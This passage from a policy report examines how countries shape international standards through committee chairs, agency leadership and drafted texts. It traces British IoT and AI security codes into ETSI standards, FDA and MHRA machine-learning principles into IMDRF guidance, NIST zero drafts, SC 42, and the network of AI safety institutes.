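In every row, the country has 300 adopted proposals, because 3 × 44 + 7 × 24 = 300. In both the second and third rows, it has more proposals adopted in the committees it chairs, so a researcher also has to count failed proposals to tell the two rows apart. In the second row, 44 of the country's 60 proposals succeed in each committee it chairs. In the third, 44 of 88 do, which is the same rate as in the other committees.

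Even a success rate of 73 per cent wouldn't prove that holding the chair helps. The country may have sent its best engineers to those three committees, and their ability may have got one of them elected chair. The researcher would need to see what happens when the chair passes to another country and the engineers stay. If the success rate falls back towards 40 per cent, the chair was probably responsible, but if it stays at 73 per cent, the engineers' ability explains it. 3GPP would suit this test because its chairs change fairly often and it publishes the proposals that companies submit. The chair's effect may be small under rules that favour consensus, as in the earlier example of five countries and a chair.

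In rare cases, one committee officer's influence is clear enough to prove in court. Baron and Kanevskaia cite a 1982 US Supreme Court case, *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel*. The vice-chair of a subcommittee on boiler rules, who worked for the leading maker of a safety device, helped draft a question to the society. The subcommittee's chair drafted a reply suggesting that a competitor's new device was unsafe, and the leading maker used the letter to discourage the competitor's customers. The court held the society liable under antitrust law.

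In a later, less clear-cut case, TruePosition, an American company that sold technology for locating mobile phones, accused larger companies of using 3GPP chairs who worked for them to keep its method out of the 4G standard. 3GPP's governing bodies did not find that the chair had broken procedure. These cases show that a chair can favour an employer, but not how often it happens.

### Leaders and staff of international organisations

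Counts of UN officials raise the same problem for countries. Among roughly the 80 most senior officials in the UN Secretariat each year from 1947 to 2007, Finland, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and Ireland had the most posts relative to their population. Sweden had about 0.1 per cent of the world's people and more than 4 per cent of the posts, while China averaged about 1 per cent. In 2007 Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand still held 47 per cent of the posts, with 12 per cent of the world's population.

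But population may be the wrong yardstick. Differences in population account for only about 11 per cent of the variation in countries' shares of senior posts, whereas their UN dues, which closely follow the size of their economies, account for about 70 per cent. Diplomatic effort also matters. When a country's share of the world's embassies rises by one percentage point, its share of senior posts tends to rise by 0.6 or 0.7 points. This estimate comes from comparing each country with itself over time, so the Nordic countries' good reputation can't explain it. But this is evidence about how countries win posts, not about whether the posts bring them anything that their money and embassies would not have brought anyway.

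To test whether a leader's nationality matters, researchers need to compare leaders from different countries, but governments often prevent this by keeping the same posts. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Exploring Member State Dominance Over UN Senior Appointments*, the General Assembly has said that, as a general rule, nobody should succeed a compatriot in a senior post. Even so, the same countries have kept the leadership of several departments since 2007.

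The specialised agencies change leaders more often. In 25 UN agencies, including the ITU, a country's professional staff grew about 4 per cent a year faster between 1996 and 2022 while one of its nationals was head or deputy head. A country with 100 professionals in an agency would gain about 4 extra after one year and about 20 extra after five. The number of clerical and support staff, whom agencies mostly hire locally, did not change. These figures compare each country with itself in the same agency before and after its national took office, which removes the effect of fixed advantages such as being a founding member. There was no sign of faster growth before the leader arrived.

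This is the best evidence that a leadership post brings a country something extra, in this case more staff. Whether those staff then change the rules is a separate question. The leaders' home governments also gave the agencies more money, which may explain part of the gain in staff. A government that has decided to take an agency seriously might campaign for the top job and increase the agency's funding at about the same time, in which case the leader would get credit for a decision made at home.

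Research on lending goes further by looking at decisions. *Partisan technocrats* (Copelovitch and Rickard, 2021) studied the managing directors of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble and attaches conditions to the loans. Under a managing director from the political left, the IMF required less labour-market liberalisation, meaning fewer reforms that make it easier to dismiss workers or cut benefits such as pensions.

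Their explanation is ideology, which helps to separate a leader's influence from that of the leader's country. Every IMF managing director has been European, by an informal understanding with the United States, so nationality varies less than it would elsewhere. In 2011 Christine Lagarde, a centre-right French politician, succeeded Dominique Strauss-Kahn, a French Socialist. France had the same votes before and after, so a change in lending would be hard to attribute to French power. But the IMF has had only a dozen managing directors in eighty years, so one financial crisis that coincides with a change of leader can look like the effect of the leader's politics.

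Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Biased bureaucrats and the policies of international organizations*, avoided this by studying officials lower in the hierarchy, the mission chiefs, who are mainly responsible for dealing with a particular borrowing country. According to a summary of the work, *How IMF Mission Chiefs' Biases Shape Lending Conditions*, they matched the careers of 835 mission chiefs to more than 15,000 loan conditions. The conditions differed with the ideology of the person who designed them. With so many officials, one unusual crisis or person affects the results much less.

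Nationality has some effect on staff decisions. Across more than 1,700 World Bank projects, local companies won more contracts when the Bank employee supervising the project was working in their home country. Favouritism may not be the reason, because closed tenders, a common warning sign of corruption, seem to have been less frequent in those projects. The employees may have known which local firms could do the work.

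The IMF results give reason to doubt counts of officials by nationality. Officials from one country can prefer different rules, and officials from different countries may prefer the same rule if they trained in the same way. The scientists who set radio exposure limits came from several countries but mostly shared a test for evidence, so a table of their nationalities would have made them look more diverse in approach than they were.

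### AI work at the ITU

Huawei employees held some of the ITU posts most relevant to AI. According to *Global Rivalry*, they chaired Study Group 16, the multimedia committee, whose work included uses of AI, and temporary focus groups on AI standards. In 2019, press reports that Chinese companies were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition caused alarm in the West, and *Global Rivalry* mentions continuing unease about the companies' leading role in that field.

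An ITU member can submit a proposal without holding any post. To link these proposals to the leadership posts, one would have to show that the chairs helped them advance, for instance by giving them more meeting time than rival texts. The content of the proposals is a better reason for concern. A standard that covers only technical matters, such as the quality of a face image, can make a surveillance system easier to buy and sell without any discussion of whether the police should use it. This can happen under a chair of any nationality if the members think that question belongs elsewhere.

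The ITU has since merged Study Group 16 with another committee to form Study Group 21, which also works on benchmarks for AI models. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop that built on this work, held on 8 July 2026 during the ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva. At the same summit, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry, launched an initiative on evaluating large AI models. It invited organisations around the world to pool their testing capacity and benchmarks.

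That initiative could matter more than holding a chair. If Büthe and Mattli are right that arriving early is valuable, a shared set of benchmarks would be a good start. But so far the academy has only invited foreign testing bodies to take part, and it isn't clear how many will accept.

The ITU's member states elect its five top officials every four years, with one vote per state. They also elect the 12 members of the Radio Regulations Board and the 48 states on the Council, according to the ITU. They held these elections again in Doha in November 2026. The table compares the results, as reported in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (Alexander, 2026), with those of 2022.

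| Post | Elected in 2022 | Elected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary-general | Doreen Bogdan-Martin, United States | Doreen Bogdan-Martin, United States |
| Deputy secretary-general | Tomas Lamanauskas, Lithuania | Adel Darwish, Bahrain |
| Director, radiocommunication | Mario Maniewicz, Uruguay | Eric Fournier, France |
| Director, standardisation | Seizo Onoe, Japan | Seizo Onoe, Japan |
| Director, development | Cosmas Zavazava, Zimbabwe | Nele Leosk, Estonia |

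Bogdan-Martin ran unopposed and won 164 of the 173 votes cast, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. In 2022, Bogdan-Martin beat a Russian candidate, Rashid Ismailov, by 139 votes to 25. Candidates from Brazil, the Bahamas and Bahrain contested the deputy's post, and the vote went to a third round, The Peninsula's *Bogdan-Martin re-elected ITU chief as deputy's election heads to third round* (2026) reports. The United States and China both won seats on the Council and the Radio Regulations Board. Russia won none of these posts or seats, and no African candidate won any of the five top posts.

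Alexander, who as an American official managed the end of US government oversight of the internet's address system, concludes that democracies now control the ITU's leadership. That is mostly right, though Bahrain is a monarchy with little democracy. It is less clear what this control gives them, because the five officials run the ITU's staff and budget, while study group members write the technical recommendations.

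The ITU's recent history suggests that the top job carries less influence than either side fears. Houlin Zhao, who had worked for China's posts ministry before joining the ITU, was secretary-general from 2015 to 2022. 9DASHLINE's *How China became the standard maker* describes how the ITU changed in this period from an obscure organisation into a main site of the rivalry between China and the West. Yet Huawei's "New IP" plan to redesign the internet's basic protocols failed there during Zhao's term.

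Bogdan-Martin also counts as a shared official because she worked at the US Commerce Department's telecom agency before moving to the ITU. The clearest use of her office so far has been to bring people together. In July 2026 Bogdan-Martin, President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, head of the American software company Salesforce, launched an AI commission of about 44 members. Tanner and colleagues list among them executives from the American companies Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and Qualcomm, and leaders of countries such as Estonia, Nigeria and Kazakhstan. An American secretary-general may find it easier to get those executives to take part. But the commission's stated priority is to connect the 2.2 billion people still offline, and it doesn't write standards.

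Of the five elected officials, Onoe is closest to the AI texts, because the standardisation bureau supplies the staff for Study Group 21. Onoe came from the Japanese mobile operator NTT Docomo, so a count of former government officials would miss the post. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that the Doha conference also agreed that the ITU should advance AI standards over the next four years. A separate assembly of member states appoints the study group chairs and is not due to meet again until 2028.

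## Comparing texts: from national draft to international standard

Lists of chairs and editors show who was in a position to shape a text. To see how the text changed, a researcher can compare the national and international versions and mark every passage that the committee copied, changed, dropped or added. The researcher then has to find out who edited each version, which usually takes other documents, such as meeting slides, because a published standard rarely names its editor. Small words need the most attention because standards bodies use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation, so a committee can turn a duty into advice by changing one word.

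Three recent chains suit this method, because both ends are public and officials described the link between them in writing.

| | Connected devices | Security of AI | AI in medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| National text | British code, October 2018 | British code, January 2025 | Principles of the US, Canadian and British regulators, October 2021 |
| Its size | 13 guidelines | 13 principles | 10 principles |
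| International text | ETSI TS 103 645, February 2019, then EN 303 645, June 2020 | ETSI TS 104 223, 2025, then EN 304 223, adopted by January 2026 | IMDRF N88, January 2025 |
| Its size | 13 headings, and 68 provisions in the 2020 version | 13 principles | 10 principles |

### Thirteen guidelines for connected devices

Manufacturers used to ship many internet-connected household products with the same username and password, often "admin" for both. In March 2018 Britain's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) published a draft code to stop this and other bad practices. It published the final version, the *Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security* (2018), on 14 October. "IoT" stands for the Internet of Things, the term for such products. DCMS wrote the code's thirteen voluntary guidelines with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority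 on cyber security.

The international text came from ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, whose members include companies, governments and research bodies. *ETSI standards on consumer IoT security* (Pandza and Meister, 2020) dates the start of ETSI's work to June 2018, between the British draft and the final code. ETSI finished in February 2019 and published *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2019) as TS 103 645, a technical specification, which ETSI can approve on its own.

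The guideline on passwords went through three versions in under a year. The IoT Security Foundation's *Code of Practice for Security in Consumer IoT* (2018) reproduces the draft, in which every device password "must be unique and not resettable" to a universal factory default. The final code, as published by DCMS, replaced "must" with "shall". ETSI kept that sentence and added a second "shall" before "not be resettable". ETSI's drafting rules forbid the word "must" except in direct quotation, so the British officials had probably adjusted their national text to suit ETSI before submitting it. They may also have chosen "shall" because it is common in technical standards everywhere.

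Other passages match too closely for coincidence. The British code defines "associated services" as the digital services linked to a device, and gives mobile apps, cloud storage and links to messaging services as examples. ETSI's definition gives the same examples in the same words. The thirteen headings also come in the same order in both texts. But ETSI's introduction lists the British report of March 2018 as one of seven sources, without singling it out. The references therefore understate the British contribution, and only a comparison of the two texts shows that the code was the template.

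ETSI did make changes in 2019. The British guideline on security flaws had one sentence requiring companies to give researchers a public contact for reporting flaws, and another recommending that they act on reports in a timely manner. ETSI made each a numbered provision, so that a tester could check them separately, and added a third on monitoring products for new flaws.

The larger changes came when ETSI turned the specification into a European Standard, EN 303 645. National standards bodies across Europe hold a public enquiry and vote on a European Standard, then must withdraw any conflicting national standard, in this case by 31 March 2021. ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2020) keeps the thirteen headings, with some rewording, and adds a clause on data protection. It also requires manufacturers to report how they have applied the standard and to record why they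 skipped any recommendation. Pandza and Meister count 33 requirements and 35 recommendations.

The 2020 European Standard also leaves associated services out of scope, although the British code and the first ETSI text both covered them. Comparing only the headings would not reveal this change. If a baby monitor stores its video on the manufacturer's servers, the British code's guidelines apply to both the monitor and the servers. The European Standard applies to the monitor and the way it communicates with the servers, but the servers themselves need some other rule.

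British officials wrote the template, and Jasper Pandza, an official at DCMS, was the rapporteur who edited the European Standard that grew out of it. ETSI also incorporated the core of a German specification, DIN SPEC 27072, after a joint German and British technical study, and members of a committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC made substantial contributions.

This chain tests the rival theories better than the Basel accord does, because in that case Britain and the United States had both the posts and the leading financial centres. Market size explains little of Britain's success here, since Britain is a middling market for household electronics and had left the European Union less than five months before ETSI adopted the standard on 19 June 2020. Büthe and Mattli's argument about early movers explains more, because Britain arrived with a complete text when, according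 to Pandza and Meister, manufacturers complained of "a jungle of guidance". The post of rapporteur probably helped Britain keep the structure intact through two rounds of drafting, but it didn't stop ETSI from narrowing the scope.

The standard then spread beyond Europe. Singapore's labelling scheme for connected devices builds on it, and the current version, ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2024), has an identical Australian counterpart. Pandza and Meister judged it unsuitable as a harmonised standard under the EU's law on radio equipment, so manufacturers could not use it to gain a presumption of compliance. Britain later legislated on the subjects of three of the standard's provisions: default passwords, reporting of flaws and periods of software support.

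### The same route for AI security

Officials planned the second chain from the start. In May 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had taken over the digital work of DCMS, asked for comments on a draft code for the security of AI systems. *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* already proposed taking the code to a global standards body. The draft was based on guidelines that the NCSC had published in November 2023 with CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, and that 19 international partners had endorsed.

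NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, a set of slides, gives the results of the consultation. The government held 12 workshops and received 123 responses, five of them from governments. Of the respondents, 80 per cent supported the approach, 11 per cent opposed it and the rest did not know. Respondents chose to write in, so the figures are weak evidence of opinion among AI developers in general.

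DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) appeared on 31 January 2025. Its thirteen principles run from staff training to the disposal of old data and models, and the first eight contain 51 numbered provisions. The department said it used "shall" and "should" to match the wording of standards bodies. In its response to the consultation, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, DSIT also named the ETSI documents that the code and an accompanying guide would become, TS 104 223 and TR 104 128.

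ETSI published both in 2025, and national standards bodies then considered the specification as a European Standard, EN 304 223. DSIT and the British Standards Institution ran briefings to collect comments on the draft, including an online session on 6 November, according to *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*. Issy Hall, a DSIT official, wrote the post for the AI Standards Hub, a British programme that helps organisations take part in standards work. The national bodies have since adopted the standard. British officials were therefore involved at every stage, writing the code, submitting it and organising the British response to the result.

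The British code and the ETSI version differ in scope on paper, but little in practice. The code refers to "AI systems" throughout, while Hall describes the European Standard as a baseline for AI models and systems. But provision 9.1 of the code already required developers to test "all models, applications and systems" before release. The AI code also draws on the first chain. Under the 2018 code, companies that sell devices were to give security researchers a public contact as part of a policy for reporting flaws. Provision 6.4 of the AI code requires developers and operators of AI systems to publish such a policy.

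A count of government posts would leave out the person who drafted the implementation guide. DSIT commissioned it from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos, who also helps lead work on a widely used list of security risks in language models. Officials from DSIT and the NCSC reviewed each version.

This chain is the clearest case so far of a government writing a national text in order to export it. It is weaker evidence that the British changed other countries' choices, because CISA had co-written the guidelines on which the code is based, and agencies from many countries had endorsed them a year before the code existed.

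Anyone who repeats this comparison later will need to use the January 2025 version of the British code. The British government has promised to update the code to mirror the ETSI standard, and techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reported in January 2026 that this would happen soon. After the update, the two current texts will match even where ETSI made the change, so comparing them will no longer show which wording came from the British code and which from ETSI.

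### Ten principles for medical devices

On 27 October 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published ten principles for developers who use machine learning in medical devices, such as those that look for tumours in X-ray images. MHRA's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021), the British copy, names the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) as a body that could take the work further. The IMDRF is a voluntary group of regulators that writes common guidance for its members.

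The forum approved a project in January 2022 (Torres, 2023, *Good Machine Learning Practice*). Melissa Torres, an FDA official, presented it in March 2023 under the label "USA / UK". The stated goal was to build on the three regulators' document, partly to protect against divergence between countries. Matthew Diamond of the FDA and Russell Pearson of the MHRA chaired the working group. A year later, Shedd, also from the FDA, reported that the group was drafting from the "earlier trilateral" text, with updates for generative AI (Shedd, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Working Group*).

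The group published its draft on 1 July 2024 and the final version, IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), in January 2025. Read line by line, nearly every principle in the final version differs from its 2021 counterpart, although the subjects and their order are the same and *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* (Al-Faruque and Mezher, 2025), a trade press article, called the two sets "practically identical". The table shows the main changes.

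| Principle | Three regulators, 2021 | IMDRF, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Expertise | Draw on several disciplines | Also understand what the device is for |
| 3. Representative data | Patients' age, gender, sex, race and ethnicity, among other things | Adds location and medical condition, and covers the data used for monitoring |
| 4. Separate training and test data | Keep the two independent | Adds that outside validation should be in proportion to risk |
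| 5. The reference that counts as the right answer | Use the "best available methods" | Use a reference that is "fit-for-purpose", and record why |
| 7. People and AI together | Applies where a person is in the loop | Applies to any device, with attention to overreliance and foreseeable misuse |
| 10. Monitoring after release | Be able to monitor the model in use | Be able to monitor it at "an appropriate level", according to risk |

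The change to principle 7 matters most. In 2021 the regulators asked developers to consider human factors, including whether people could interpret the model's output, only if a person was "in the loop". A developer could argue that software which acted on its own fell outside the principle. The 2025 text plainly covers such software. It calls for an assessment of the device in the place where people will use it, including how it interacts with patients and carers. The factors it lists include the user's skills, the user's understanding of the model's limits and the device's level of autonomy. However, this list replaces the word "interpretability", and the requirement now concerns what users understand about the output.

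Developers may find the revised Principle 5 easier to meet, since a reference can suit its purpose without being the best available. However, they now have to document their reasons.

In June 2024 the same three regulators published further principles on transparency, including advice on designing information around the people who will read it. Al-Faruque (2024), in *IMDRF publishes AI/ML guiding principles echoing US, UK, Canadian regulators*, noted that the IMDRF's draft of 1 July did not include them. Two of the three agencies supplied the working group's chairs, so the principles should have been in the draft if chairs could insert whatever their agencies had just agreed. Timing is the most likely explanation, because a committee is unlikely to reopen a finished draft within weeks, but the group didn't add the principles as a set to the final text either.

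The chairs probably had their influence early. The project was an American and British proposal with a mandate to build on an existing document, so the group had a template before its first meeting, and the chairs had little need to steer after that. The group kept the template even as the forum's overall leadership changed. The European Union chaired the forum in 2023 and the United States in 2024, and Naoyuki Yasuda of Japan signed the final document.

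IMDRF's *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-enabled* lists as members regulators from about twenty countries, including Kenya, Cuba, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, and staff of nine companies, including Siemens, Philips and Medtronic. It lists nobody from China's regulator, although China belongs to the forum. Some of the smaller agencies may have welcomed a ready-made text. An FDA official told MedTech Dive that countries with perhaps three people at their regulator should not "reinvent the wheel" and could rely on the reviews of others. That fits the explanation that governments copy to save time.

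FDA's web page *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* now presents the IMDRF version and mentions the 2021 principles as its forerunner. The IMDRF group's leadership has hardly changed. Diamond and Pearson were still its chairs in September 2025, when they presented its work in *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-Enabled Devices* (2025). Pearson's successor, Gabriela Commatteo, comes from the same British agency, much as one Bank of England official succeeded another as chair at Basel. Under these chairs, the group has written a longer draft on managing AI devices from design to retirement, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), with an appendix that links each step to the ten principles.

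### Whose committee is SC 42?

In these three chains, each text can be linked to a country fairly easily. This is much harder in SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, where the breakdown of officers by nationality depends on how one counts them.

SC 42's own records show strong American leadership. ANSI still holds the secretariat, and ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the parent committee, lists Heather Benko of ANSI as committee manager. The parent committee created SC 42 at a meeting in Vladivostok in 2017 and, in the same resolution, appointed Wael William Diab as chair, with the United States as his national body. ISO lists his term as ending at the end of 2027, after ten years as chair.

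Diab is a vice president for standards and strategy at Futurewei Technologies, according to ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026). Futurewei is Huawei's American research company, so Diab counts as American by national body but Chinese by corporate parent. The telecom data had the same problem with Huawei engineers who lived in Europe. Under ISO's rules, a chair represents neither a national body nor a company. Membership has grown under Diab to more than 50 participating national bodies, which suggests few countries regard the chair as a reason to stay away, though it doesn't show that he is neutral.

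The posts below the chair are spread across many countries. In November 2024 people from eleven countries held SC 42's thirteen posts of convener, or head of a working group. Japan and Britain had two each, and the United States and China had one each. The list of editors is more informative, because editors write the drafts. In October 2020 SC 42 reappointed editors for eleven projects. Britain supplied the editors of four, Germany and France of two each, and India, Japan and China of one each. None came through the American body, which then held both the chair and the secretariat. Germany's two projects included the standard on AI concepts and terminology, whose definitions later drafts have to use.

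American officials do take part, and NIST staff now edit the incident-reporting format. But NIST stresses in its slides that government bodies are only one group of "stakeholders among many" in the American system. Companies lead INCITS/AI, which sets the American position in SC 42, so an American vote there may reflect the wishes of software companies more than those of the US government.

America's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, directs the State and Commerce departments to use the American position in diplomatic and standards bodies to press for approaches to AI governance that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The plan treats national influence as something a government can direct, but in SC 42 the government would have to work through a private committee. SC 42's chair, Diab, works for a subsidiary of a company that Washington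 regards as a security threat. ANSI gave him a medal for international cooperation in 2025.

It seems more useful to examine each text than the committee. The countries that matter for a given standard are probably those whose experts proposed the project, supplied the first full draft and served as editor, and these can be three different countries.

### Zero drafts, step by step

NIST's main attempt to supply first drafts is the AI Standards Zero Drafts project, which it announced in March 2025. The process has six steps:

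1. NIST proposes topics and asks the public which to take up. It offered four and chose two, the documentation of AI datasets and models, and the testing of AI systems.
2. It publishes an outline and collects comments. Both outlines came out in 2025.
3. It publishes a full draft for comment. The first, on documentation, appeared in July 2026, with comments due by 16 September. The testing draft is to follow.
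4. It revises the text, in more than one round if necessary, and submits it to INCITS/AI.
5. INCITS/AI decides whether to propose it to SC 42 as a new project. For the project to start, two thirds of the national bodies that vote have to approve, and at least five have to promise active participation.
6. An SC 42 working group revises the draft through rounds of comments and ballots until the members agree on a standard.

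NIST says it started the project because AI standards take too long to write and many people with relevant knowledge never join a standards committee. Anyone can comment on a zero draft by email without joining a committee, though NIST decides what to do with the comments.

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) is the agency's first draft. It provides templates for public documents that describe a dataset or a model, and requirements that let readers check whether a company has filled them in properly. Its language, like that of the British AI code, follows ISO and IEC conventions so that SC 42 could work on it without rewriting it. NIST notes that "shall" carries no regulatory intent here and only states what a company must do to claim conformity.

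The choice of scope shows how much a first draft can settle before anybody votes. The original topic included documentation of whole AI systems. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) proposed to narrow it to datasets and models, and the July draft leaves systems to future work on the grounds that practice there is less mature. A model here means its architecture and parameters, so the template would not cover the separate filter that a chatbot company often adds to block dangerous answers.

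The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, objected. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, it argued that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact, and it pointed to several existing research frameworks for documenting systems. NIST addressed part of the objection by naming system documentation as future work. SC 42's members could still widen the scope, but they would have to write the part on systems themselves, while the American text on models would already be finished.

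NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) states that the agency would have no special influence after submission. In the draft of July 2026, NIST expects to "contribute heavily" in the ISO process, though as "just one voice among many". The two statements are compatible, but the second is more realistic because NIST will know the text better than any other participant. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026) adds that comments received too late for the draft may still inform NIST's contributions to later standards work.

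British officials took their codes into ETSI and one of them edited the result, whereas NIST hands its draft to a private committee, which may decline to propose it. The American route is slower. Sixteen months passed between the announcement and the first full draft, while ETSI published its device standard eleven months after the first British draft. NIST has a faster route outside ISO, through the network of AI safety institutes, which built its first guidance on NIST AI 800-2. Arvind Raman has headed both NIST and the American member of that network since July 2026.

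### When like words mislead

A text comparison can mislead because two rules may share words but differ in effect, or resemble each other even though nobody copied.

The simplest difference in force is between "shall" and "should". The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Code of Practice* for connected devices has a password principle much like the British one. It extends the principle to cloud accounts and adds that passwords must be hard to guess, but it uses "should" throughout instead of "shall". Software that measures overlapping words would rate the two principles as similar, even though the Australian one covers more and is less binding.

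Larger differences can exist even where texts use the same noun. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official AI policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China, dated 2023 to 2025. For each set, they counted the words that appeared within fifteen words of "safety" and scored each pairing by how much more often the two words occurred together than chance would predict, with 1 as the maximum. The highest-scoring word was "health" in the EU texts (0.52), "robustness" in the American texts (0.38) and "stability" in the Chinese texts (0.24). They conclude that the governments use "safety" to refer to a certified product in Europe, a system to be improved in the United States, and part of the social order in China.

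The result fits the four safety philosophies described earlier, but the method exaggerates the contrast somewhat. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so its neighbours would differ from those of the English word in any field. The European set contains a product law, and product laws everywhere mention health. The American set includes Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, so it describes an earlier policy. Still, two delegations in SC 42 could agree on a sentence about "AI safety" and each understand it to involve different duties.

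Common expertise can be mistaken for influence. *A Code of Practice for Security in Consumer IoT Products and Services*, a blog post in favour of the British device code, says the code contains "nothing truly ground-breaking". Its writer had seen the mobile phone industry solve many of the same problems years before. The IoT Security Foundation, an industry group, matched the British draft to its own existing checklist, which already had detailed rules on passwords. Any competent committee would have banned universal passwords in 2018, so finding the ban in two texts doesn't show that one influenced the other.

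DCMS ran into this difficulty when it compared its code with guidance from other organisations. Its *Mapping of IoT Security Recommendations Guidance and Standards to CoP* (2018) warns that differences in style meant functional equivalence could not be established, and that readers should take the matches as "indicative only". The department also traced which outside documents the texts cited. Two texts that cite the same sources may resemble each other even if neither copied the other.

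A comparison can also get the direction of influence backwards. NIST's 2023 risk framework defines an AI system as an "engineered or machine-based system" that generates outputs for a given set of objectives, and ISO's terminology standard has a very similar definition. The international text came first in this case. The ISO standard came out in 2022, and both definitions resemble one that the OECD adopted in 2019. The US Congress used nearly the same words as the OECD in a 2020 law. A researcher looking for American influence could mistake the similarity for evidence of it. The zero drafts will complicate comparisons further, because the documentation draft takes its definitions of "AI system" and "AI model" from ISO. If SC 42 adopts it, some text that appears American will have come from ISO.

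Scholars who trace the descent of old manuscripts face the same problem. They look for shared mistakes and arbitrary choices, because scribes working independently may both get a passage right but are unlikely to make the same mistake. The equivalent in AI rules is a feature that expertise alone doesn't dictate. The ten medical principles could be listed in more than 3.6 million orders, and the IMDRF kept the 2021 order. Some orders are more natural than others, since both lists run roughly from design to monitoring, but the matching order is still much better evidence of copying than any single principle. The same is true of ETSI's definition of associated services, which uses identical examples.

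Even when it is certain that one text was copied from another, comparing them doesn't show who proposed each change. To find out, a researcher needs the intermediate drafts and comments, and the bodies differ in how much of this outsiders can see. NIST makes the comments on its zero drafts public, so researchers will be able to learn who asked for a clause before the text reached INCITS/AI. Later changes are harder to trace because only committee members can log in to see SC 42's working documents.

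## The network of AI safety institutes, 2023 to 2026

NAAIMES, the network of government bodies that test AI, shows most clearly how a national AI text becomes an international one. Its members write the testing guidance in their own countries, so nearly everyone at its meetings is a shared official. The members have also published what they agreed at each stage, unlike the Basel supervisors.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

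Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when it hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute at the summit. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an American law firm, describes the American testing process as modelled on institutes abroad, and Britain's was the only foreign institute available as a model in 2023. In April 2024 the two governments agreed to test a model together and to explore staff exchanges. They have published little about any exchanges that followed, so secondments are much harder to trace in this network than at Basel.

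On 21 May 2024, at the next summit, in Seoul, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The statement created no chair, secretariat or common guidance. Germany and Italy signed but did not become members of the network in their own right. Kenya joined the network without having signed.

The network held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, with the US institute as chair. NIST's *Launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* lists three topics for the meeting: risks from synthetic content (images, sound and text made by AI), tests of large models, and risk assessments for advanced systems. The US institute released the final version of its guideline on synthetic content, NIST AI 100-4, on the same day that the network announced a joint research agenda on the subject. Governments and foundations promised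 more than $11 million for the research. The members also agreed that risk assessments should have six qualities, including transparency and reproducibility.

American, British and Singaporean experts led the network's first joint test, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its academic knowledge, its command of several languages and its tendency to invent things when summarising a text. The main lesson was that small differences in how two institutes ran the same test could change the score. In the second half of 2024, the British and American institutes also jointly examined models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

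Outsiders had already seen that the network's design might favour one country. *Safer together*, an essay by members of the think tank The Future Society, compared three kinds of secretariat. A permanent one in a single country would be stable, but the host might dominate the network's priorities. A rotating one would spread influence more equally, but the agenda could drift. One hosted by an international organisation such as the OECD would look neutral but move slowly. The network's members chose something closest to rotation, with an American chair and then a British coordinator.

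In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) attributed the two countries' advantage to their institutes being in the same jurisdictions as leading AI companies, which lets them learn more from the developers, and to the unusual experience the British institute had built up. Thurnherr recommended that both share their evaluation standards by default, because these reveal few secrets and help build consensus. Thurnherr also warned that a strategy becomes harder to correct once several institutes have adopted it, and that if everyone uses the same methods, nobody checks them independently.

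### The new name

Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, a few days after it and the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. In June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the American institute into CAISI. Its new tasks were to write voluntary guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry develop standards.

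This changed what the American agency wrote. Its publications page from the earlier period, NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), offers "risk-based mitigation guidelines and safety mechanisms". The draft listed there, NIST AI 800-1, is guidance for developers on managing the risk of deliberate misuse of their models. NIST AI 800-2, published a year later in the same series, covers how evaluators should run a benchmark.

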